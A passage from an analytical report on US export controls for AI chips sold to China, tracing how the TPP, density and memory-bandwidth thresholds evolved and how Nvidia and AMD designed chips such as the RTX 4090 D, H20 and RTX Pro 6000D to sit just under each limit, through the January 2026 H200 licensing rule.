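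The formula also settles the earlier ambiguity about bit length, which can determine whether a chip needs a licence. The L40 scores 2,897 based on its 16-bit inputs, so it requires only a notification. If the formula used its 32-bit outputs instead, the L40 would score about 5,800 and need a licence.

One of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) replies to commenters contradicts the rule. A commenter asked for a clearer explanation of how to add up a chip's transfer rates, and BIS answered that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090. But neither the control text nor its four technical notes include a transfer rate, and a BIS summary of the rule lists the removal of interconnect bandwidth among the changes. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. Exporters have to follow the control text, under which the A800 and H800 need a licence.

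One commenter argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required regular review of the controls so that they would not damage US technological leadership. BIS promised to keep reviewing them, including those with numerical parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated", but did not commit to a schedule or a method.

It also left open whether a review would raise or lower the limits. The commenter was worried about harm to US companies, which is a reason to loosen controls, and the Semiconductor Industry Association later called for removing controls where technology had advanced. BIS wrote that its reviews were meant to make the controls "more effective", which sounds more like tightening.

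Another comment in the same exchange quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, who had rejected the older "sliding scale" policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of rivals and wanted as large a lead as possible. BIS described its controls as consistent with his policy. Under a sliding scale, the government has to raise a limit whenever the best US chips improve, to keep the gap from growing too wide, but it has no such reason to raise the limit if the goal is the largest possible lead.

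## Why high-end gaming cards came under the rules

A gaming card can contain the same silicon as a data-center chip, so in October 2023 BIS had to decide how far its new limits should apply to consumer cards. Note 2 to 3A090 exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers from every limit except the TPP ceiling of 4,800.

The exemption covers Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card with the same die design as the L4, a small data-center card that needs a licence because of its density. The RTX 4070 has a TPP of 1,866 and a density of 6.3, according to Nvidia's specifications, so it would also need a licence if Nvidia sold it for servers. According to CSET, BIS wanted to avoid controlling advanced chips that would be hard to use in data centers for training large AI systems.

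BIS did not say why it kept a ceiling of 4,800 for all other chips. The most likely reason is that 4,800 is roughly the A100's level, and a chip that powerful could be useful for AI however its maker markets it.

### The RTX 4090 and the card below it

Only one of the gaming cards that Nvidia was selling in October 2023 was over the ceiling. This was the GeForce RTX 4090, its fastest, which had gone on sale a year earlier. Nvidia lists its dense speed as 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

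TPP = 660.6 × 8 = 5,285

which is 10% over the limit. The card's 16-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same result.

The RTX 4090's arithmetic speed exceeded the 2022 limit from the start, but its interconnect bandwidth was far below 600 GB/s. The card has no NVLink, so it exchanges data with other chips through its PCI Express slot, the standard socket for expansion cards, at about 64 GB/s counting both directions. Only the interconnect condition had kept the RTX 4090 out of 3A090, so the card came under the rule when BIS dropped that condition.

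The next card down, the RTX 4080, has a TPP of 389.9 × 8 = 3,119, which is 35% below the ceiling. It uses the same technology on a smaller die, and its density of 8.2 is close to the RTX 4090's 8.7. Nvidia had no gaming card between the two at the time, so BIS could have put the ceiling anywhere from about 3,200 to 5,200 and the RTX 4090 would still have been the only Nvidia gaming card above it.

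### Notification instead of a licence

A gaming card over the ceiling faces looser rules than a data-center chip with the same TPP. Its seller can use License Exception NAC, the notification route for paragraph b chips, no matter how high the card's TPP is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the seller to have a written purchase order before shipping anything except samples. The seller files the same details as for a data-center chip, including a data sheet or similar document that shows how the maker designed and marketed the card. After the 25-day wait, the seller checks BIS's tracking system for either a confirmation number, which it enters in the export declaration, or an instruction to apply for a licence. The waiting period pauses if the government runs out of funding, a catastrophe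 such as extreme weather interrupts its services, or the filing system fails for several days.

One filing can cover many shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the stated quantity and dollar value. Both figures can be estimates of future sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 licence applications from the rule's other changes. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the notification requirement as a way for the government to collect information about exports of less advanced chips.

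At first the notification requirement depended on the card's destination. For example, CSET noted that an RTX 4090 could be shipped to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu in Vietnam without a licence. In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever the card is shipped. But resale inside China still requires no notification, so BIS may never learn about buyers after the first.

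The procedure works better for a company ordering a known number of cards for its own use than for a product sold in shops, and BIS can always respond by requiring a licence application. This is probably why Nvidia designed a slower card for China.

### Two cards built to fit under 4,800

The GeForce RTX 4090 D appeared in December 2023. Nvidia reduced the number of tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, from 512 to 456, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* reported from Nvidia's Chinese website. General-purpose cores fell from 16,384 to 14,592. TechNode's *Nvidia launches Chinese version of RTX 4090 to bypass US regulations* (2023) put this cut at 12.8%, but the core counts give 10.9%, the same as for the tensor cores. The memory stayed the same, and so did the standard clock speed of 2,520 MHz, so the TPP fell in proportion:

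TPP = 5,285 × 456 / 512 = 4,707

This is 1.9% below the limit. Tensor cores on this chip come in groups of eight, and Nvidia could have left one more group working and stayed under the limit, with a TPP of 4,789. It may have left the margin because companies that build cards around its chips often raise the clock speed a little. MSI's GeForce RTX 4090 D 24G GAMING X SLIM can run at 2,535 MHz, which gives it a TPP of 4,735, and ASUS's ROG-STRIX-RTX4090 D-24G-GAMING can run at 2,550 MHz, which gives it a TPP of 4,763. With the extra group of cores, the ASUS card would have been over the limit at 4,846.

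For the next generation, Nvidia reduced the card's AI speed instead of its core count. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 838 × 8 = 6,704, which is 40% over the limit, so cutting enough cores to comply would have made it much slower in games. The RTX 5090 D, announced in January 2025, kept all 21,760 general-purpose cores, the clock speed and the memory. According to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025), its advertised AI speed was 2,375 trillion operations per second, down from 3,352 for the RTX 5090, while its speed at ray tracing (simulating how light travels through a scene) was the same.

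The advertised figures are for 4-bit numbers and assume sparsity, so the dense speed of the RTX 5090 D is half of 2,375, or 1,187.5, and

TPP = 1,187.5 × 4 = 4,750

or 1% below the limit. Nvidia must have slowed the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic as well, or those formats would have given a higher TPP.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose cores | 16,384 | 14,592 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
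| TPP | 5,285 | 4,707 | 6,704 | 4,750 |
| Compared with 4,800 | 10% over | 1.9% under | 40% over | 1.0% under |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 |

It isn't clear how Nvidia enforces the lower AI speed. Lilly's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* reports a reviewer's claims of built-in restrictions and raises the possibility that hobbyists would get around them. ASUS's *ROG ASTRAL 夜神 RTX5090 D O32G GAMING* runs at 2,580 MHz, about 7% faster than Nvidia's standard. On an ordinary card, that would raise the TPP to about 5,090, but ASUS still lists the AI speed as 2,375. ASUS may have copied Nvidia's number, or the card may limit its AI speed regardless of clock speed.

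The RTX 5090 D also shows that TPP leaves out memory. Its TPP is 10% lower than that of the RTX 4090, which needs a notification, but it has a third more memory and 78% more memory bandwidth. It is probably the better card for generating text with a language model, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Notebookcheck later reported rumours of a successor with 24 GB of memory and a narrower memory connection, changes that would not affect TPP.

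### Whether gaming cards belong under the rules

Much of the case for covering high-end gaming cards is that a test based on marketing is weak. The RTX 4090 uses the same die design as the L40S, and its TPP is only 10% lower. Yet an application to ship the L40S to China faces a presumption of denial, while the RTX 4090 needs only a notification. Nvidia advertises AI performance for this generation of chips, including an 8-bit engine that it introduced in the H100's generation. A buyer who wants computing power has no reason to care how a chip is marketed. BIS seems to have been uneasy about the test too, since in the 2023 rule it asked the public for help to "more specifically define" chips that are not for data centers. A ceiling on TPP at least limits what a vendor can gain by marketing a chip for other uses.

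*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes some gaming cards as potential substitutes for data-center chips. There is a market for gaming cards as general computing hardware, and the rental site Vast.ai offers the RTX 4090 for between $0.06 and $2.00 an hour.

The evidence from China is more anecdotal. Press reports from late 2023 described workshops that took the processor and memory off RTX 4090s and mounted them on new boards for use in AI servers. Later conversions doubled the memory to 48 GB. The work makes sense because a large gaming card doesn't fit well in a server. The ASUS version of the RTX 4090 D takes up three and a half expansion slots, while an L40 server card takes two. But the reports don't establish how many cards ended up in data centers, and it would take a great many to matter next to the A800s and H800s that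 Chinese companies had already bought legally.

Opponents of the control can reply that even a refitted card is poor at training very large models, which is BIS's stated concern. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would need at least 117 RTX 4090s for memory alone, compared with 35 of the 80 GB A100s. The RTX 4090 also loses half its 16-bit speed when it keeps running totals in 32 bits, as training software normally does. It then performs 165 trillion operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for the A100, even though the RTX 4090 has a higher TPP.

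The RTX 4090 also has slower links to other chips than the A100. In the earlier estimate for eight chips sharing every layer of a model, an A100 took about 5 microseconds per token and layer. An RTX 4090 would take about 2.7 times as long, with 8.2 microseconds to calculate using 32-bit totals and 5.4 to send data. A workshop can add memory to the card but not NVLink, because the chip was built without it.

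Those numbers are a good reason not to treat an RTX 4090 as equal to an A100, but a weaker reason to leave it uncontrolled. A developer can divide the work in ways that need less communication, as DeepSeek did, and running a finished model is much less demanding than training one. A model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 35 GB, which fits on two ordinary RTX 4090s or one of the 48 GB conversions. The case for controlling gaming cards therefore depends largely on BIS's goal. They are a minor gap in the rules if BIS only wants to slow the training of the largest models, but a more serious one if it wants to limit the total amount of AI computing in China.

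The rules also affected people who buy these cards to play games. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it restricted companies from "selling consumer technologies worldwide". Chinese buyers of the RTX 4090 D paid 12,999 yuan, the launch price of the full card, for 11% fewer cores. This was a modest loss for gamers, and with the RTX 5090 D Nvidia limited the loss almost entirely to AI users.

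The ease of reselling gaming cards supports arguments both for and against restricting them. The cards are small and sold in shops all over the world, so a determined buyer can have them carried into China despite the rule, while honest customers have to settle for the slower version. But if sales in China were unrestricted, server builders could buy any number of the fastest cards from any distributor, and Nvidia would have no way of knowing.

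The control's biggest weakness is that the RTX 4090 needed only a small cut in performance to comply. Nine RTX 4090 Ds do as much arithmetic as eight RTX 4090s, with more memory in total. It's hard to see how such a small difference could have held back a Chinese AI company. The RTX 5090 D's 29% cut is more significant, and the gap will grow if the ceiling stays the same while the full-speed cards improve.

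### Successive generations against the same line

The 4,800 limit was far above the TPP of any gaming card when Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020. The table compares the limit with the top card of each generation and a card from the class below. The TPP figures are calculated from Nvidia's dense speeds.

| Launch of top card | Top card | TPP | Share of 4,800 | Card below | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
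| 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,822 | 38% | RTX 2080 Super | 1,427 | 30% |
| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 2,278 | 47% | RTX 3080 | 1,905 | 40% |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 110% | RTX 4080 | 3,119 | 65% |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 140% | RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 75% |

The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from less than half the limit to above it. Cheaper cards reach similar levels some years later. The RTX 5070 Ti, two steps below the top of the 2025 range, has a TPP of 2,812, higher than that of the RTX 3090 Ti, Nvidia's fastest gaming card in early 2022.

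Note 2 keeps the density limits from applying to most of the RTX 40 and RTX 50 cards in Nvidia's specifications. It can't keep the 4,800 ceiling from covering more consumer cards as they improve, because the ceiling is also fixed.

In late 2026 the TPP limit is still 4,800. The RTX 5090 is the only standard gaming card in Nvidia's RTX 50 series above it, and the RTX 5080 is 25% below. When the RTX 5080's successors will reach the limit depends on how fast TPP grows with each generation. It rose by only 15% from the RTX 4080 to the RTX 5080, and at that pace they would reach 4,800 in two more generations. It rose by 64% from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 4080, and another increase of that size would bring the next card to about 5,900.

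## The H20 and the addition of memory bandwidth

The October 2023 limits covered a chip's processing performance and die area but not its memory. Three weeks after BIS announced them, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new data-center chips for China. They had believed the new rule closed every loophole, but found that one of the three, the H20, would generate text faster than the restricted H100. The H20 went on sale in China in 2024 after some delay (Tom's Hardware, *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*).

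### Three chips under three limits

The H20 uses the same die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic turned off. Specifications published by Tom's Hardware give it 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

and its performance density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9. Both figures fall inside the unrestricted zone, which for a single-die chip of this speed ends at a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. The TPP limit was the tighter one, since the density limit alone would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600.

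| | H20 | L20 | L2 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 296 | 239 | 193 | 1,978 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 | 15,824 |
| Logic die area (mm²) | 814 | 609 | 294 | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.91 | 3.14 | 5.25 | 19.44 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 48 | 24 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 864 | 300 | 3,350 |
| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | none | none | 900 |

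Nvidia kept each chip just under a different threshold. The H20 is 1.3% below the TPP limit of 2,400, the L20 is 2% below the performance density limit of 3.2, and the L2 is 3.5% below a TPP of 1,600, where the density limit begins to apply.

The H20 is 85% slower than the H100 at arithmetic but otherwise gives up little that matters for AI. BIS had dropped the interconnect condition, so Nvidia could give the chip full-speed NVLink, more than twice as fast as the H800's. Nvidia also gave it six working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of the H100's five, which accounts for its extra 16 GB and 19% higher memory bandwidth.

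### Why a slow chip can write quickly

A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does only two operations with each one, a multiplication and an addition. Memory often can't deliver the parameters as fast as the arithmetic units could use them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth in Nvidia's data-center chips, so this gap has widened.

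A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, which fits on either chip. To generate one token for a single user, the chip must read the whole model once and perform 140 billion operations. Reading takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 (70 GB / 3,350 GB per second) and 17.5 on the H20. The operations take 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.47 on the H20. The H20 therefore produces about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48, and both chips' arithmetic units are idle more than 97% of the time.

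Companies that run models for the public group requests into batches. Each reading of the parameters then serves the whole batch, but the amount of arithmetic grows with every request added. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit on the H20's speed at about 37 simultaneous requests and on the H100's at about 295. The H100 becomes faster than the H20 at around 44 requests, and by 295 it is 6.7 times as fast.

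Long conversations favor the H20 because a chip keeps intermediate results for every conversation in memory and rereads them for each new token. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 GB of memory left and the H20 has 26 GB. In a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B, an 8,000-token conversation takes up about 1.3 GB if the chip stores these results in 8 bits, so the H100 has room for 7 conversations and the H20 for 19. A single H100 therefore could not use its spare arithmetic capacity on conversations of that length. A server that spreads the model over eight chips can hold hundreds of these conversations, enough for the H100's arithmetic capacity to matter again.

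These figures assume peak speeds, but they are close to published ones. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at peak and has a 25% shorter wait between tokens when batches are small. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted the chip banned, describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 for inference (running a finished model). It doesn't limit this claim to small batches, so it overstates the H20's advantage for a busy service.

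The H20 is much slower than the H100 at processing prompts. A chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together and needs to fetch the parameters only once, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. A 10,000-token prompt takes 1.4 quadrillion operations on the same model, or 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 on an H20. Training also depends mainly on arithmetic. A company would need about 13,700 H20s to match the peak arithmetic of the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3.

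Chinese companies trained models on the H20 anyway. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) point to Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024 and says it trained on H20s. They argue that better software can overcome any limit on hardware. The example shows that a team can train a large model on the H20, but not that doing so is cheap or quick. They also overrate the chip by putting its performance at three-quarters of the H100's, when by TPP it is 15%. The H20's large memory and fast links probably helped Tencent as much as its software did.

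By then, inference also mattered more for building models than it had in 2023. The Institute for Progress notes that developers use it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also need more inference because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. BIS had written the 2023 limits with training in mind. They did not cover memory bandwidth, and the H20's high bandwidth made it strong at inference.

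### The December 2024 control on separate memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only HBM that companies sell separately from processors. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) added paragraph 3A090.c, which covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of the memory stack or its package divided by its area. Each of the H20's six stacks delivers about 670 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of around 6 GB/s per square millimetre.

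Every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit, so the control amounted to a ban on the whole category. BIS limited bandwidth density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let chip designers use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. It had adopted performance density a year earlier for the same reason. License applications from companies headquartered in China face a presumption of denial. BIS aimed to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which depended on imported HBM. But according to the Institute for Progress, the plan leaked nearly six months ahead, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

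The technical note to 3A090.c excludes HBM that shares a package with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. HBM attached to a simple control chip is still covered, so a seller can't avoid the control by adding a minimal amount of logic. BIS reasoned that once memory is part of an AI chip, the limits on that chip in paragraphs a and b are enough.

But adding memory changes neither a chip's TPP nor its density, so the H20 remained below the control thresholds. Chinese chip designers could still get HBM by buying H20s, which each had six stacks attached, although they could no longer buy the stacks separately. BIS had explained in the same rule that HBM is critical for both training and running models, and that a fast processor can't reach its full capabilities without it.

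### The letters of April 2025

By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion worth of H20s, about 1.3 million chips by the Institute for Progress's estimate. That many H20s have the same total TPP as about 195,000 H100s, but the same total memory bandwidth as 1.55 million.

The institute argued that BIS could stop the shipments without a new rule. A separate control prohibits supplying chips for a supercomputer in China, even chips below the 3A090 limits. A facility can qualify as a supercomputer if it can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second. An H20 performs 74 trillion per second in a shortened version of the 32-bit format, so about 2,700 of them reach the threshold. The buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 data centers to stay below it.

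For the longer term, the institute suggested two alternative rules to BIS. One would restrict any data-center chip packaged with export-controlled HBM, and the other would add memory bandwidth to the parameters in 3A090. It thought the first was simpler and the second easier to adjust.

The government had already told Nvidia on April 9 that the H20 needed a licence for China, and on April 14 that the requirement would last indefinitely (Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, and that the government was worried about supercomputers. BIS had returned to its August 2022 method of sending a private letter that defined the limits by reference to an existing chip.

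The numbers came out through Intel, which sells AI chips called Gaudi. investingLive, relaying a Financial Times report, lists the limits that Intel gave its Chinese customers. A chip needs a licence if it has any of:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more,
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together.

The same three numbers appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a bill that would write them into law.

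The H20 is far over the memory limit but under the interconnect limit, since its NVLink and its connection to the server add up to 1,028 GB/s. The combined limit matters because, without it, a chip just below each of the other two limits could have a total of almost 2,500 GB/s. A designer who uses nearly all of the 1,400 GB/s allowed for memory has only about 300 GB/s left for links, which is enough for an ordinary expansion slot but not for NVLink near full speed. The L20 and L2 have so little memory and interconnect bandwidth that they stay below all three limits.

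The government's reason for choosing 1,400 GB/s is unclear. The new limit was slightly below the bandwidth of the first A100, from 2020 (about 1,555 GB/s), whereas the TPP and density limits had been close to that chip's values.

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, but reported $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter. Before the requirement arrived that quarter, the company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s. It couldn't ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. A company can check its designs against a published limit, but it has no protection against a letter that adds a new measure after the chips are made.

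### The reversal and the 15% payment

The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences, according to S&P Global. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) reports that the reversal was part of an agreement made in trade talks with Beijing, and Fortune (2025) also links it to the trade truce. The chip had not changed since April, nor had the risk the government cited for the ban, which was the chip's use in Chinese supercomputers.

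Former officials from administrations of both parties, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, wrote that the April ban had been right. Republican Representative John Moolenaar also objected to resuming shipments and asked the Commerce Department for a briefing. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* gives two arguments for selling the H20, that it would not let Chinese developers build anything they couldn't build on domestic chips and that sales might keep Huawei from setting AI standards abroad.

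That case depends on the quality and number of China's domestic chips. The Institute for Progress cited reports that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60% of the H100's inference performance. It also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts to make only about a million 910Cs. If so, 1.3 million H20s would have been a large addition to what China could make itself.

In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, the H20 and AMD's MI308. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Export Control Reform Act prohibits any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some commentators thought the August deal might violate the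 constitutional ban. A percentage of revenue also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales, which is hard to reconcile with a control justified by national security.

The licence requirement stayed in force. In late 2025, shortly before the administration decided to allow the more powerful H200, the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* described H20 approvals as limited.

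### Two cards just below 1,400

Nvidia had meanwhile started on another redesigned card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. heise online's *Cat and mouse*, citing Reuters, reported that the company planned to begin mass production as early as June 2025. The card is a slower version of one for workstations and servers. It uses GDDR7 memory instead of HBM and has no NVLink.

Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that the RTX 6000D has 19,968 general-purpose cores, down from 24,064, and 84 GB of memory, down from 96. Removing four of the 32 memory chips lowers the bandwidth from 1,792 to about 1,568 GB/s, which is still over the 1,400 GB/s limit. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* puts the final bandwidth at around 1,398 GB/s, so Nvidia must also have run the remaining chips about 11% slower.

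Nvidia also reduced the memory bandwidth of its gaming card. The first RTX 5090 D, designed in January to stay under the TPP ceiling, kept the full 1,792 GB/s. Its successor, the RTX 5090 D V2, has the same number of general-purpose cores but 24 GB of memory instead of 32. Before its release, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GDDR7* listed it as the RTX 5090DD, with a 384-bit memory bus and 1,344 GB/s. At the same memory speed, adding another 32 bits would have raised the bandwidth to 1,456 GB/s, over the bandwidth limit.

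| Chip | Memory bandwidth (limit 1,400 GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (limit 1,100 GB/s) | Total (limit 1,700 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 |
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 |
| RTX 5090 D | 1,792 | 128 | 1,920 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 1,344 | 128 | 1,472 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 |

*Interconnect figures for the three RTX cards assume a current full-width expansion slot.*

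The House bill exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers from all its limits. Nvidia cut a gaming card's memory, which suggests that it understood the letters to have no such exemption or didn't want to take the risk.

The new limit did restrict text generation. The RTX Pro 6000D takes 50 milliseconds to read the 70 GB model from the earlier example, so it produces about 20 tokens per second for a single user, roughly a third of the H20's speed. The institute's simpler proposal, a ban on chips packaged with HBM, would not have covered this card, and Nvidia could have kept its memory at full speed.

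But the bandwidth limit applies to each chip and has no equivalent of the performance density threshold. Three RTX Pro 6000Ds have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H20, though communication is slower because the cards have to exchange data through their expansion slots. Tom's Hardware gives a price of about $7,000 per card, while the H20 orders work out at about $12,300 per chip, so the new card cost over 60% more per unit of bandwidth.

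### How China responded

Chinese buyers had a third option, the smuggled RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware found these cards on sale in China for as little as $3,500, half the price of the RTX Pro 6000D, and they had 28% more memory bandwidth. The standard 5090 has only 32 GB of memory, but workshops were selling converted cards with up to 128 GB. Two people involved in purchasing told the South China Morning Post that demand for the 6000D was weak and that it was expensive for what it did.

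In mid-September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that several companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands, a small number compared with the 1.3 million H20s on order in the spring. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D* cites industry sources who expected little effect on Samsung, which made most of the card's memory, because the volumes were small. Tom's Hardware suggested that buyers might have held back because they expected the ban. Some were also waiting for the H20, which Washington had agreed to license in July but which had not arrived.

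The regulator's order fitted a wider policy of replacing Nvidia. China required state-backed cloud companies to buy at least half of their AI chips from domestic suppliers, and Huawei open-sourced the software for its Ascend chips to attract developers. But DeepSeek gave up on training its next model on Ascend chips because of unstable performance and poor communication between chips, and China's big cloud companies still depended on Nvidia's software.

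## The higher threshold of January 2026 and the response in Congress

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200. Since late 2022, the leading data-center chips Nvidia had sold there were all cut-down versions of other products. The H200 is a standard product with the H100's processor and larger, faster memory. Its TPP is 15,824, more than three times the main limit in 3A090 and almost seven times the H20's.

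The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule left the limits in 3A090 alone, so an exporter still needs a licence to send an H200 to China. It changed how BIS treats the application. Exports to China and Macau now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip has both:

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

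The exporter must also meet a list of conditions. BIS issued the rule without asking for public comment and did not explain how it chose the two numbers.

### The H200 and the MI325X against the limits

BIS names two chips as examples of what the new policy covers, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is about 25% below both limits. The MI325X is much closer. AMD lists its speed as 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so

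TPP = 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919

which is 0.4% below the limit. The chip's top clock speed is 2,100 MHz, and another 9 MHz would take it over.

| Chip | TPP | Compared with 21,000 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Compared with 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 25% under | 4,800 | 26% under |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 0.4% under | 6,000 | 8% under |
| B200 | 36,000 | 71% over | 8,000 | 23% over |

*Calculated from the manufacturers' published dense speeds.*

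BIS appears to have taken the MI325X's figures and rounded them up. In 2022 and 2023 it had set limits just below the A100 to restrict that chip. This time it seems to have set them just above the fastest chip it was willing to license.

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's. It exceeds the new limits, so it remains under a presumption of denial. But it consists of two identical dies, and a chip with only one die and half the memory would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, well within both limits. The January test has no performance density limit that would exclude such a chip. It has no interconnect limit either, although the exporter must report the figure.

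### The conditions on a licence

BIS wrote in its summary of the rule that the policy covers chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The regulation itself does not include that cutoff. It requires exporters to report how many units of the chip they have shipped to US customers and to explain any change in its specifications since launch.

The total TPP that an exporter ships to China and Macau also cannot exceed 50% of the total TPP it has shipped to customers in the United States for domestic use, counting the same product since its launch. For a single chip model, this allows at most one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped to those US customers.

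The cap rules out chips made only for China, which Nvidia had been designing since 2022, because it is set at half of a chip's US shipments and these chips have none. A vendor could still try to license a half-size Blackwell if it first found enough American buyers, and if BIS did not hold it to the date in the summary.

Because the count starts at launch, Nvidia began with an allowance based on all the H200s it had already shipped in the United States. The allowance grows only while US customers keep buying the H200, and they can buy newer chips instead.

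The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. The second condition is hard to meet for newly made H200s, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, builds Blackwell chips with a closely related process. It is much easier to meet for chips already in a warehouse.

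These supply conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill by Republican Senator Jim Banks that would have given American customers first access to advanced chips. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. It passed the Senate as part of the annual defense bill but was dropped in negotiations with the House. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says that the bill's core principles were included in the January rule.

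A laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. It can test a sample it picks from each batch, and it checks the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. Under the ordinary rules, BIS relies on the manufacturer's figures. Independent testing is an improvement, though there was little doubt about the H200's speed. It would matter more for a chip as close to the limit as the MI325X.

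Because of the testing, and because the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, Nvidia has to bring the chips there before sending them to China. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that eligible chips face a 25% tariff when they arrive in the United States. The tariff gives the government a share of each sale without the constitutional problem of the 15% payment on the H20, because the ban on export taxes does not cover tariffs on imports.

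The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, describe the buyer's physical security, and list the customers in China and certain other countries who will use the chips remotely. The exporter gets much of this information from the Chinese buyer, and BIS has few ways to check it inside China.

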